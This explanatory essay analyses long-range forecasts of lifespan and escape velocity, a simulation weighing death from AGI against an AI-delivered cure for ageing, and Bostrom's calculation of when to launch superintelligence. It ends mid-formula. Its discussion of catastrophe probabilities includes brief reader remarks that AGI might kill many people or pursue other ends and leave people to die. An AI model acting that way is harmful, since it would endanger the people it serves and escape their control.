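In October 2022 Metaculus opened a tournament with Our World in Data on 30 measures of human progress. Forecasters estimated each measure for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. An average of 19 people forecast each question in the public version. A separate group of about 20 professional forecasters, chosen from the most accurate 2% of Metaculus forecasters, answered 20 of the questions and explained their reasoning. Metaculus published the results in February 2023.

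One measure was life expectancy at birth in the G7 countries, weighted by population. The United States has more than two fifths of the group's population, and the professionals expected its poor record to hold the average down for another decade or so. For 2023, they mostly started from the United Nations projection and adjusted it for COVID. For 2032, they hoped for cancer vaccines and wider use of anti-obesity drugs such as tirzepatide, and many allowed for a short rise in deaths from a pandemic or a war. They saw a small chance that advanced countries would reach longevity escape velocity by 2052.

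For 2122, several of them added ten years or more, and in some cases 25, to the UN's projection of life expectancy for 2100. If the UN figure were 90, their forecasts would be between 100 and 115. At the pace of Oeppen and Vaupel's record line, ordinary progress would add 5.5 years between 2100 and 2122. A new kind of medicine would then have to add only four or five years to reach the ten-year increase, but about twenty to reach the 25-year one.

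The professionals also left more room for error above their central estimates than below. They gave some weight to claims that nobody can live past 150, but still allowed for longer lives. One expected lifespans to be effectively indefinite by 2122.

The report's opening summary goes further than these comments by attributing much longer lives in the G7 to "the achievement of longevity escape velocity", although only some of the forecasters thought escape velocity could be reached by then. The numbers don't fit the summary well either. A life expectancy of 90 that rose by a year every year would take 25 years to reach 115, so even a forecaster who added 25 years to the UN figure was not counting on escape velocity before the late 2090s.

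### Futures that the forecasts leave out

If humanity died out or stopped having a developed society before 2122, Metaculus would declare the result of the life expectancy question ambiguous and nobody's forecast would count. It applied this rule to all but two of the 30 questions, because otherwise the answers would be hard to interpret. For instance, a forecast of no terrorist killings in 2122 could mean that the forecaster expected either world peace or human extinction.

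Under the rule, humanity is extinct if the population falls below 5% of its earlier peak. A developed society has ended if the world's yearly output falls below $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of today's. The G7 forecast therefore estimates life expectancy assuming that civilisation survives. Someone deciding how much to save for old age needs a figure without that assumption.

Suppose that a person of 20 would live to 120 on average if civilisation survived, but that there is a 16% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them at 70. Their life expectancy is then 0.84 × 120 + 0.16 × 70, or 112 years. Conditioning on civilisation's survival therefore raises the forecast by eight years, and would raise it by more if the catastrophe came sooner.

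The same tournament's question about world population did not exclude extinction, and forecasters gave a 16% chance that fewer than 500 million people would be alive in 2122. In their comments on 2052, they had mentioned nuclear war, accidents with AI, synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology as possible causes of a collapse.

However, the 16% covers more than disasters, because Metaculus defined "human" narrowly. The definition includes only beings who could have children with typical people of 2022, using only medical help that was possible in 1900. If by 2122 most people had radically altered their genes, or lived as software copied from their brains, the official population could be close to zero while everyone was doing well. Metaculus accepts that such a future might be good, but left these people out of the count for simplicity. Some forecasters had this kind of future in mind,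 since they discussed uploaded minds in their comments on other questions. The published number doesn't show how much of the 16% they assigned to it.

This definition also affects the lifespan forecast. It excludes catastrophes, but also the futures in which technology changes human bodies the most, which are probably the ones with the longest lives. The forecast therefore covers only worlds where people are still much as they are now, so a moderate result is unsurprising.

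Estimates of extinction elsewhere on the site are much lower. In Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, the median of 1,285 forecasters was 1% in January 2025, with the middle half between 0.1% and 8%. A fall to 400 million people would be a catastrophe but not extinction, and the tournament's date was 22 years later. These differences could explain a good part of the gap, though they don't make either number more reliable.

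Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the tournament report also plays down extremes by marking the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each forecast on its charts. One reader had expected much wilder results by 2122 and suggested that they might lie outside these bounds. Another replied that excluding extinction might explain some of the apparent confidence.

The first reader's point holds even without exclusion. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a life expectancy of 500 years in 2122, and spreads the other 80% evenly between 90 and 110. The 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are then about 96, 103 and 109. A chart of them would look like a forecast of steady progress, though the mean is 180 years.

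### Questions about very long lives

Outside the tournament, about 1,600 people on Metaculus have forecast whether someone born before 2001 will live to 150, the question behind Austad and Olshansky's bet. The median forecast was 29% in January 2025, but forecasters disagreed widely, with the middle half ranging from 10% to 60%. The median later reached 30% and was 25% in July 2026.

The site lists factors beside the forecast, including genetic limits on lifespan, Alzheimer's disease and the limited use of rapamycin, but none that concern AI.

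Several other questions need a word about what they measure:

- In Metaculus' *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* (2021), a single country has to reach that pace and sustain it.
- In Metaculus' *When will any country have a life expectancy at birth* (2019), the threshold is 100 years for both sexes together.
- In Metaculus' *By 1 January 2067, will any medical interventions for healthy adults extend* (2020), the treatments must add 25 years or more to the average life of people who are not ill to begin with.
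- In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension treatment?* (2024), the clock starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do nearly all human intellectual work.

The table gives these forecasts with their dates. Where the answer is a year, it is the median.

| Event | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
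| Someone born before 2001 reaches 150 | 29% | 1,358 | January 2025 |
| The same | 25% | about 1,600 | July 2026 |
| First person reaches 150 | 2134 | 18 | October 2025 |
| A country reaches escape velocity | 2060 | 137 | December 2024 |
| The same | 2050 | 140 | about September 2025 |
| The same | 2054 | 142 | October 2025 |
| A country's life expectancy reaches 100 | 2062 | 104 | December 2024 |
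| Treatments add 25 years by 2067 | 58% | 104 | October 2025 |
| Radical life extension within five years of AGI | 35% | 49 | January 2025 |
| The same | 65% | 88 | October 2025 |

The estimate for life extension after AGI nearly doubled in nine months, and so did the number of forecasters. Some forecasters may have changed their minds, or the new ones may have been more optimistic than the earlier ones. With so few participants, the median can change a lot without any news about ageing.

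The dates for escape velocity are also much less certain than the medians suggest. In December 2024, the quartiles on Metaculus were 2039 and 2189, with 17.4% of the probability after 2499. That 17.4% presumably includes the probability forecasters assign to escape velocity never happening.

On Metaculus in October 2024, the forecast for the longest verified lifespan by the start of 2050 was 126 years. This is surprisingly bold. Pearce and Raftery gave an 89% chance that someone would reach 126, a figure the World Economic Forum (2021) also published, but their deadline was 2100. Anyone who reaches 126 by 2050 is already over 100. If half of all people die each year after 110, about one in 65,000 of those who reach 110 will live to 126. At that rate, an even chance of one such person by 2050 would require about 45,000 people to have reached 110 by 2034. That is about forty times the number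 of verified deaths at 110 or over in the main international database. The database is incomplete, but the forecast still seems to require either a medicine that soon helps centenarians or a good deal of luck.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, are more optimistic than Metaculus forecasters about a 150-year life. In March 2026, a Manifold question with 88 traders gave a 48% chance that someone born before 2001 would live that long. *Will anybody born before 2000 live to be 150?*, another Manifold question, had 211 traders and a price of 58% in May 2026. Slightly fewer people qualify under the second question, so its price should be no higher, all else being equal. But it also counts time spent as an uploaded mind, which may explain the difference.

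One trader there found it hard to believe that medicine would not have improved enough by 2119. Another replied that no treatment has extended mouse lifespan more than cutting calories by 40% does, so ageing could well remain uncured for another 50 to 100 years.

### Whether the forecasts fit together

The answers to some of these questions constrain each other. Everyone who turns 150 by the end of 2150 was born before 2001. The median date in Metaculus' *When will the first person reach 150 years of age?* (2024) is 2134, which implies at least an even chance that someone born before 2001 will reach 150, but the direct forecast for that event is 25%.

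Only 18 people answered the question about the date, so they may just be a hopeful group. The form may also have accepted no date after 2199, when the question closes. Their median would then assume that somebody reaches 150 by that year. Both forecasts could then be right, but only if the chance of anyone reaching 150 before 2200 is 50% or less.

The forecasts for escape velocity and for a 150-year life are harder to reconcile. If a country reached escape velocity in 2054 and stayed there, its people born in 2000 would be 54 at the time. An American man of that age today has about a 0.7% chance of dying within a year. At escape velocity, progress cancels the effect of ageing, so a man who had that risk in 2054 would keep it each year. His chance of living another 96 years, to 150, would be 0.993^96, or about one half.

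Even a later escape velocity, in 2080, would be enough. A man born in 2000 would then be 80, with an annual risk of death of 5.6% on today's figures, and his chance of surviving another 70 years to reach 150 would be a little under 2%. In any large country, that would mean thousands of 150-year-olds.

A forecaster who gives escape velocity a 50% chance by 2054 and a 150-year life a 25% chance must therefore think that, if escape velocity arrives by then, there is at least a 50% chance that nobody will live to 150. They could hold both views if they expect the progress to stop. Each year of escape velocity raises the age people can hope to reach by about a year, so getting from Calment's 122 years to 150 would take about 28 such years. Ten years of escape velocity followed by a return to slow progress might be enough for the escape velocity question to resolve yes, but still leave the record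 below 135.

Catastrophe is another possible explanation, since nobody can reach 150 if humanity dies out first. But it cannot explain much for forecasters who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%. The tournament's 16% would explain more, although part of that probability covered futures in which people changed beyond recognition.

The simplest explanation is that different people answered. People who forecast the date of escape velocity are probably more interested in life extension, and more hopeful about it, than the average of the 1,600 people who answered the question about 150. A quarter of the forecasters on that question gave 60% or more in January 2025, which would fit escape velocity in the 2050s quite well. The tournament's professionals, by contrast, saw only a small chance of escape velocity by 2052, two years before the forecast on the separate question reaches even odds.

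Another two forecasts are in the wrong order, with the faster gain in lifespan expected before the slower one. In October 2025, the median forecast among 72 forecasters was that lifespans would start to rise by more than 0.75 years per year in June 2062. The median date for a country to gain a full year per year was eight years earlier, although that country would already have passed the slower pace. The slower pace may have to hold in more than one country, which would explain some of the difference.

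Other forecasts are more consistent with each other. In December 2024 the medians were 2060 for escape velocity and 2062 for a life expectancy of 100. Life expectancy in the leading countries is now about 85. If it followed the trend in record life expectancy, it would be about 94 in 2060, and a gain of one year per year from then on would bring it to 100 in 2066, four years later than the median forecast.

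The 65% chance of radical life extension soon after AGI can also fit a low estimate of the chance of a 150-year life, but only under certain assumptions. Suppose there is an even chance of AGI by 2035. The chance of a widely available treatment by 2040, when people born in 2000 would be 40, is then at least 0.5 × 0.65, or about a third. A forecaster who still gives a 150-year life only a 25% chance must doubt that the treatment would extend life enough. For example, if it added 20 years and nothing better followed, the record would rise from 122 to about 142.

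In October 2025, the 142 forecasters on will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) gave a 2% chance of extinction over the same five years. Together, the two forecasts imply about a one-in-three chance that AGI will have neither ended ageing for most people nor killed everyone by then.

The most extreme question is Metaculus' *When will the first biological human to live to the age of 1000 be born?* In July 2025 the median of its 191 forecasters was 2298, with 31% of the probability after 2999. The lower quartile was 30 October 2025, so the forecasters gave about a 25% chance that the first person to reach 1,000 would be born by then. This is almost the same as the chance given on the other question that someone born before 2001 would reach 150.

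This is less absurd than it looks, because a medicine that let somebody live to 150 would probably have slowed or stopped ageing, and a few people out of billions might then live for many centuries. De Grey also expected the first people to reach the two ages to be born only a few years apart. But the forecast requires civilisation to last until about 3000 as well, and a quarter is a high probability for all of this to happen. Some of the forecasting looks careless. The forecasters put 2.3% on a birth date before April 1893, but nobody born that early is still alive, so this is a mistake unless they expected doctors to revive a frozen body.

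### Scoring a forecast for 2150

Forecasters on Metaculus earn points when a question resolves, which encourages careful answers if that happens within a few years. But the site plans to resolve the last part of *What will the population-weighted average life expectancy at birth be* (2022) in August 2123, when very few of the people who answered it will be alive unless lifespans increase greatly.

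According to Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, the tournament's $20,000 in prizes rewarded accuracy only for the one-year and three-year forecasts. For 2032, 2052 and 2122, $4,000 of the total rewarded insightful comments instead. Forecasters therefore had a financial reason to argue persuasively about life expectancy in 2122, but not to predict it accurately.

The possibility of catastrophe makes the incentives worse. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a forecaster who said, half as a joke, that the best strategy on human extinction is to enter the lowest probability the site allows. If humanity survives, the forecaster collects the points, and if it doesn't, nobody will care about the score. The post suggests that some people take this advice seriously, which would pull the 1% estimate down. The same problem affects the question about a 150-year life, where someone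 who answers "no" because they expect a catastrophe collects no points if they are right.

Markets have a different weakness, which is that traders gain little by correcting prices on questions that resolve far in the future. With the price of "yes" at 48%, a trader on Manifold who is certain that nobody will reach 150 can buy "no" for 52 and receive 100 in 2150, a return of about 0.5% a year. An optimist who buys "yes" earns only slightly more. Traders can profit earlier if the price moves, but then they are betting on what other traders will believe.

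The published record covers short-term questions. For those that settled in 2021, the combined forecasts on Metaculus had a Brier score of about 0.107. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The forecasters clearly have some skill at short-term questions, but that skill may not extend to questions such as what gene therapy will do by 2100.

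Researchers can at least check whether long-range forecasters are right about the near future. *Assessing near term accuracy* tests this for a tournament on risks to humanity, using 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, did about equally well. Both groups clearly beat educated members of the public, but both underestimated progress in AI.

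That error could affect the dates for longevity, because forecasters expect AI to come first. In Metaculus' *Will artificial superintelligence precede the achievement of longevity escape velocity* (2020), 142 forecasters gave a 92% chance in September 2025 that superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) would arrive before escape velocity, if either arrives by 2300. If they have underestimated AI in the same way, their dates for escape velocity may be too late. But faster AI progress helps only if a shortage of intelligence is holding medicine back, and the test gives no evidence about that.

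A few questions about ageing will resolve soon enough for their forecasts to be checked, though some have very few participants. In February 2025, the forecast in Metaculus' *Will an FDA-approved diagnostic test that predicts individual response to longevity interventions* (2025) was 75%, based on widely varying answers from three people. The same page listed a 33% chance that regulators would approve an Alzheimer's treatment based on partial reprogramming before 2035.

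It also listed a 22% chance that, before 2032, an FDA-approved treatment would make people at least ten years younger by some measure of biological age. By October 2025, Metaculus had this at 17%, based on 17 forecasters. Over the same eight months, the forecast for radical life extension after AGI rose from 50% to 65%. These forecasts are consistent if forecasters expect the important treatments to come from AI after 2032. In that case, a "no" on the 2032 question would be only weak evidence against their longer-term forecasts.

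## A simulation of one person's future

Forecasters on Metaculus answer separate questions about AGI, extinction and very long lives. In 2023 a pseudonymous author, born in 2001 and living in the United States, combined such estimates into a forecast of their own life. The author's post has two titles, *Immortality or death by AGI* and *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*. X-risk is short for existential risk, a danger that could wipe out humanity.

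### How the simulation works

A computer simulates the same life many times with different random draws, and counts how each one ends. A single run has up to five steps:

1. The program draws the year in which AGI arrives. The author fitted the distribution by hand to Metaculus' forecast at the time, and its median was 2034.
2. For every year until then, the program uses American death rates for men to draw whether the person dies.
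3. If the person is still alive, it draws whether humanity survives AGI. The author assumed that survival is likelier the later AGI arrives, up to a limit of 98%.
4. If humanity survives, there is an 80% chance that AGI will eventually produce a cure for ageing.
5. If it will, the program draws the length of the wait from an exponential distribution with a mean of five years. People go on dying at the old rates until the cure comes.

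With that distribution, the chance of waiting more than t years is e^(−t/5). Half of the waits are shorter than 3.5 years, and 86% are shorter than ten.

| Outcome for someone born in 2001 | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Dies before AGI | 10% |
| Dies from AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but a cure for ageing never comes | 11% |
| Survives AGI, but dies waiting for the cure | 1% |
| Lives to see the cure | 43% |

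Many of the 11% would die early too, rather than of old age in an otherwise normal world. The author doubted a cure mainly because humanity might choose to replace living people with something it valued more, or might survive AGI and then succumb to another catastrophe.

### Which inputs carry the result

The chance of living to see the cure is a product of four numbers:

(1 − d) × (1 − c) × s × (1 − w)

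Here d is the chance of dying before AGI, c is the chance that AGI kills a person who lives to see it, s is the chance of an eventual cure, and w is the chance of dying during the wait for the cure. The published results imply that d is 0.10, c about 0.39, s 0.80 and w about 0.02, which gives 43%. The table changes one input at a time. For the longer wait, it assumes the person is about 30 when AGI arrives.

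| Change | Dies before AGI | Dies from AGI | No cure | Dies waiting | Sees the cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 35% | 11% | 1% | 43% |
| Nobody dies before AGI | 0% | 39% | 12% | 1% | 48% |
| AGI kills 10% instead of 39% | 10% | 9% | 16% | 1% | 64% |
| Chance of a cure is 40% instead of 80% | 10% | 35% | 33% | under 1% | 22% |
| Mean wait is 20 years instead of 5 | 10% | 35% | 11% | 6% | 38% |

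For a young adult, the result depends mostly on the catastrophe probability and the chance of a cure. The life table, the only input based on records of actual deaths, matters least. Even a wait for the cure that is four times as long lowers the result by only five points.

The author also ran a milder variant with more conventional estimates. It assumes that AGI comes later, and that the chance of AGI killing everyone is 15% if it arrives in 2023 and falls exponentially to 1% by 2060. According to the post's summary, the variant's timelines are twice as long as Metaculus', but according to its description of the method, they are three times as long. Three must be right, because the original median was 11 years away in 2023, and tripling that gives the stated median of 2056, while doubling it gives only 2045.

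In the variant, most people have a 1% to 4% chance of dying from AGI, and the two most likely outcomes are dying before it arrives and living to see the cure. Most of the difference from the original comes from the lower catastrophe probability. On the variant's curve, AGI in 2034 would carry about a 7% risk. Combining that curve with the original dates would give someone born in 2001 about a 6% chance of dying from AGI and a two-in-three chance of seeing the cure.

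### Birth year and the date of AGI

Older people are more likely to die before AGI, and the post finds that death from AGI and survival to see a cure are the two most likely outcomes only for people born after about 1970. These results depend on when AGI is expected, and forecasts have changed since 2023. In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032. In July 2026 it was October 2032, and by late October 2026 it was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036.

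The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a regular survey of AI specialists and skilled forecasters. In April and May 2026, the median expert put AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The two dates refer to different events. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses Metaculus' criteria, which require a single system to pass a two-hour conversation test against judges trying to expose it. According to Longterm Wiki, the system must also have robotic skills and do well on two standard tests of knowledge and programming. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

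The 2050 median also assumes that, before 2100, most members of the expert panel will agree that AGI exists. The experts gave this an 80% chance. If the other 20% counts as "later or never", the median moves to roughly 2057.

The chance of dying before each date follows from the Social Security Administration's current life table. For example, of every 100,000 men, 91,126 reach age 50 and 89,053 reach 54, so a man who is 50 in late 2026 has a 2.3% chance of dying before November 2030.

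| Age in 2026 | Dies before November 2030 | Dies before October 2032 | Dies before 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 25 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 6.6% |
| Woman of 25 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| Man of 50 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 29% |
| Woman of 50 | 1.4% | 2.2% | 19% |
| Man of 75 | 15% | 24% | 98% |
| Woman of 75 | 11% | 18% | 95% |

A 25-year-old will very probably live to see AGI if it arrives on any of these dates. A 75-year-old's chance depends almost entirely on which forecasters are right. For a man of 50, the chance of dying before AGI arrives rises from 29% to 47% if the date moves from 2050 to 2057.

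How long a cure takes also matters far more to older people. With a mean wait of five years, a man who is 30 when AGI arrives has about a 1% chance of dying before the cure, and a man of 75 has about a 20% chance. If the mean were 20 years, those figures would be 13% and 59%.

A calculation from the median date alone understates the risk to young people. A man of 22 in 2023 had about a 2% chance of dying by 2034, the median date, but in the simulation someone of that age has a 10% chance of dying before AGI. The other eight percentage points come from runs in which AGI arrives decades after the median. If there were a one-in-four chance that AGI was fifty years away, that possibility alone would add 9 percentage points to a 25-year-old man's chance of dying before it arrived.

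Forecasts of the date are also unstable. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that two forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The wording of the question can matter even more. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The researchers surveyed gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098.

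Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. However, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that Metaculus' forecasters seem unusually interested in AI. It also points out that a system could meet their definition of AGI and still be unable to do most remote jobs or help automate scientific research.

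That is a serious problem because the simulation starts the five-year wait for a cure on the day a system meets Metaculus' definition. If the first such system couldn't run a research programme, the wait would have to start later. The Forecasting Research Institute's stricter definition suits this step better, but using it would delay AGI in the simulation by about twenty years.

### The 80% and the five years

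The author chose the 80% chance of a cure "without much thinking about it", but gave a little more reasoning for the five-year wait. The author assumed that a cure requires a certain amount of intellectual work, which AGI would make much easier. The author was very uncertain how much work that is, and used the exponential distribution to keep the model simple. One reader called the assumption extremely wild, partly because experiments on ageing take so long.

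An exponential distribution is a strange choice for medical research. It makes a cure most likely just after AGI arrives, with an 18% chance in the first year. The expected wait also never changes, so after ten years without a cure, it is still five more years. A better distribution would put the chance of a cure near zero at first, since researchers would need time to run trials, and would lengthen the expected wait as years passed without a cure.

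For someone who survives AGI, the model gives a 51% chance that a cure for ageing will arrive within five years. Metaculus forecasters gave a 65% chance that radical life extension would become widely available over the same period, but a treatment could count as radical life extension without ending ageing.

Experts surveyed in June and July 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* were much more cautious. The median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Someone who believed in an 80% chance of a cure for ageing soon after AGI would have no reason to forecast 95, because life expectancy without ageing would be in the hundreds.

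The experts' habit of underestimating AI progress cannot explain this gap, because they were asked to assume that progress would be rapid. They may still underestimate what AI could then do in biology. Their forecast is a reason to doubt the 80%, but it doesn't establish a better number.

One reader of *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* thought 80% too high for a different reason. This reader argued that the people who decide an AGI's values might oppose immortality, and put the chance of that alone above 20%. The objection is fair, since a cure that nobody is allowed to use would not lengthen anyone's life. Another reader was more hopeful, thinking a superintelligence would easily find a cure, but also saw a risk that it would do something else and leave people to die.

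### Frozen death rates

The simulation holds death rates at current levels until AGI arrives. The author expected medicine to improve before then but assumed that nuclear war and engineered diseases would roughly cancel the gain. A reader objected that it is poor modelling to assume two entirely different processes cancel out.

Omitting progress makes little difference for the young. If death rates fell by 1% a year, a 25-year-old man's chance of dying before 2050 would drop from 6.6% to about 5.8%, and a 50-year-old's from 29% to about 25%. The difference is larger over a longer period. *Disability and Death Probability Tables for Insured Workers* (Maleh, Yaw and Bosley, 2026) projects improving death rates and gives a man who turns 20 in 2026 a 17% chance of dying before 67, the normal retirement age for his generation. The frozen table gives 23%. Part of that gap exists because the 17%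 figure covers only insured workers, who are probably healthier than other men.

Medical progress mostly saves older people, while a disaster such as nuclear war could kill anyone, so their effects cannot cancel out at every age. Even a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war before 2050 would outweigh the expected benefit of medical progress for a 25-year-old, but would offset only about a quarter of it for a 50-year-old.

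Another reader thought ageing was as likely to end before AGI as after it. The author accepted that some gains would come first, but said they would mainly reduce the chance of dying before AGI, which is already only 10% for someone born in 2001.

### The catastrophe probability

The author called the 39% a very rough and relatively pessimistic personal estimate. In the closest survey question, AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Portfolio gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the December 2024 survey. Only about a tenth of those invited to the later survey replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

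These answers include futures in which people lose control but stay alive. They also aren't conditional on AGI arriving during the respondent's lifetime, whereas the 39% is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of the world's people at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, assuming rapid progress. On Metaculus, 168 forecasters put the chance of extinction within five years of AGI at 1%.

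Someone born in 2001 would have a 70% chance of seeing a cure if the probability of catastrophe were 1%, 64% if it were 10%, and 58% if it were 18%. The chance of dying from AGI changes much more, from 35% in the original to under 1% with Metaculus' figure.

The claim in the post's title therefore depends on the author's pessimism about AI. In the current life table, a 25-year-old man has a 7% chance of dying before 50, so AI would be a greater danger to him than everything else combined only if it had more than about a 7% chance of killing him in those years. The experts' estimate of 5% by 2050 is lower, and it includes catastrophes that most people would survive.

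The simulation also assumes that humanity's fate is decided the moment AGI arrives. One reader imagined 20 or 30 dangerous years in which laboratories had AGI but kept it contained, and another expected early AGI to kill many people but not everyone. Metaculus forecasters expect 28 months between a weaker form of AGI and superintelligence, with an upper quartile of nearly ten years. A transition period would delay the cure and add deaths that the model leaves out.

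### Reaching 100, 150 and 1,000

The author also used the simulation to argue that Manifold's prices were too low. Several Manifold questions asked whether particular people, aged about 30 in 2023, would live to 100, 150, 200 or 1,000. The author argues that these four probabilities should be within a few percentage points of each other, because hardly anyone who used AGI's medicine to reach 100 would refuse to go on to 1,000. For someone born around 1990, the author multiplies a 40% chance of living to see a cure by a 60% chance of wanting a very long life to get a 24% chance of reaching 1,000.

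The first part of the argument is sound for a young adult if a cure is the only likely change. In the current life table, only 1% of 30-year-old men and 2.8% of 30-year-old women reach 100, so nearly all of the chance of reaching that age would come from the cure.

But a cure for ageing would not prevent accidents, violence or infection. The table starts from the author's 24% and applies the death rate of a 20-year-old American to each person from the age of 40 onwards.

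| Age | With a 20-year-old man's death rate | With a 20-year-old woman's death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 23% |
| 150 | 21% | 23% |
| 200 | 20% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 16% |

The probabilities of reaching each age are nearly equal up to 200, but the probability of reaching 1,000 is lower. For at least 95% of those who reach 100 to live to 1,000, their yearly risk of death would have to stay below about one in 18,000, less than a twentieth of the young man's. A small yearly chance of a worldwide catastrophe would widen the gap further, as would people changing their minds after 300 years.

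The argument also assumes that medicine either ends ageing or does nothing. If medicine only slowed ageing, many people might live to 100 or 120 without anyone living to 1,000. At the life expectancy of 95 that the experts forecast, for example, a large share of people would live past 100, but living to 150 might still be impossible.

The author's reply to a reader about skiing depends on the same yearly risk of death. A day's skiing carries roughly a one-in-a-million chance of death, so someone who expected to live a million years after AGI would lose about a year of expected life by going. Someone who expected to live 810 years, the average that a 20-year-old man's death rate would give, would lose about seven hours. To expect a million years, a person would have to keep their total risk of death to one in a million a year, which is the risk from a single day's skiing.

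## Bostrom's calculation of life expectancy with superintelligence

In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when developers should launch a superintelligent system. He answers mainly by comparing how many years people now alive can expect to have left, on average, with superintelligence and without it. He calculated an average, whereas the simulation of a life that began in 2001 produced a set of probabilities.

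Bostrom likens launching superintelligence to risky surgery. A patient with advanced heart disease can expect to live a few more months, with a small chance of dying each day. A bypass operation might kill the patient at once, but success would add many years. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects that comparison because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day and everyone now alive will die without better medicine.

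### The simplest model

Bostrom first considers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. If it is never launched, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is the global life expectancy at birth of about 73 minus the world's median age of a little over 30, rounded. If it is launched, he assumes medicine would keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. That gives a mean remaining life of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

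Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. The mean remaining life after a launch is then (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

At a catastrophe probability of exactly 97%, the mean is 42 years.

Bostrom's inputs are rough, but this hardly affects the threshold. A 30-year-old has already survived childhood, so has more than 43 years left on average. If the true figure were 50, the threshold would be 96.4%. Using the hazards of 20-year-old American men and women instead gives thresholds of 95% and 98%, respectively.

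The general version of the formula uses hazards and allows for a change in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly hazard before the launch and m₁ is the yearly hazard after a successful one. In the example, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. The weights q₀ and q₁ are the values of a year of life before and after the launch. If a year after the launch were worth twice as much as a year before it, the threshold would be 98.6%. If it were worth ten times as much, the threshold would be 99.7%.

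### What the 1,400 years contribute

Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents, infections and suicides. Even a life expectancy of a million years would raise the threshold only to 99.996%, but a shorter one would lower it substantially.

| Years left after a successful launch | Catastrophe probability below which the mean rises |
|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% |
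| 400 | 90% |
| 150 | 73% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 60 | 33% |
| 50 | 20% |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes the 60-year case as an example of what might happen if medicine improved but did not affect ageing itself. The 50-year case roughly matches the ten-year gain that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected from rapid AI progress.

Bostrom assumes the long life and gives reasons to think superintelligence would speed up medicine enormously, but he doesn't estimate the probability that it would end ageing. If that probability is 80%, as in the simulation, and people would otherwise still have 40 years left, the threshold is 96.5%. It falls to 77% if the probability is 10%, and to 25% if it is 1%. A person can therefore be very doubtful about a cure for ageing and still find that a launch raises life expectancy.

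Bostrom studies the probability of catastrophe, but life expectancy depends far more on the probability that superintelligence would end ageing, which he leaves out. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, mean remaining life is about 1,015 years if the chance of ending ageing is 80%, 158 years if it is 10%, and 48 years if it is 1%. Raising the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 40% would cut each of these figures by only a third.

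### Mean and median

If the catastrophe probability is 60%, a launch raises mean remaining life from 40 years to 560 but lowers the median to zero, because more than half of people die at once. The table uses Bostrom's assumption that people who survive the launch live another 1,400 years on average.

| Catastrophe probability | Mean years left | Median years left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,400 | 970 |
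| 10% | 1,260 | 820 |
| 30% | 980 | 470 |
| 48% | 730 | 55 |
| 50% | 700 | 0 |
| 60% | 560 | 0 |
| 97% | 42 | 0 |

A person who wanted to maximize their median remaining lifespan would accept a launch of superintelligence only if the probability of catastrophe were below about 48%, assuming a median of 40 years without a launch. This is about half of Bostrom's 97% threshold, and it uses the same assumptions about medicine. Between 48% and 97%, a launch increases the average lifespan but makes an early death the most likely outcome.

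### How long to wait

Developers could also launch later, after more research on safety. Bostrom models this by letting the catastrophe probability fall by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying of ordinary causes at 2.5% a year, the constant hazard that gives a mean of 40 years. The best time to launch is when the catastrophe probability has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

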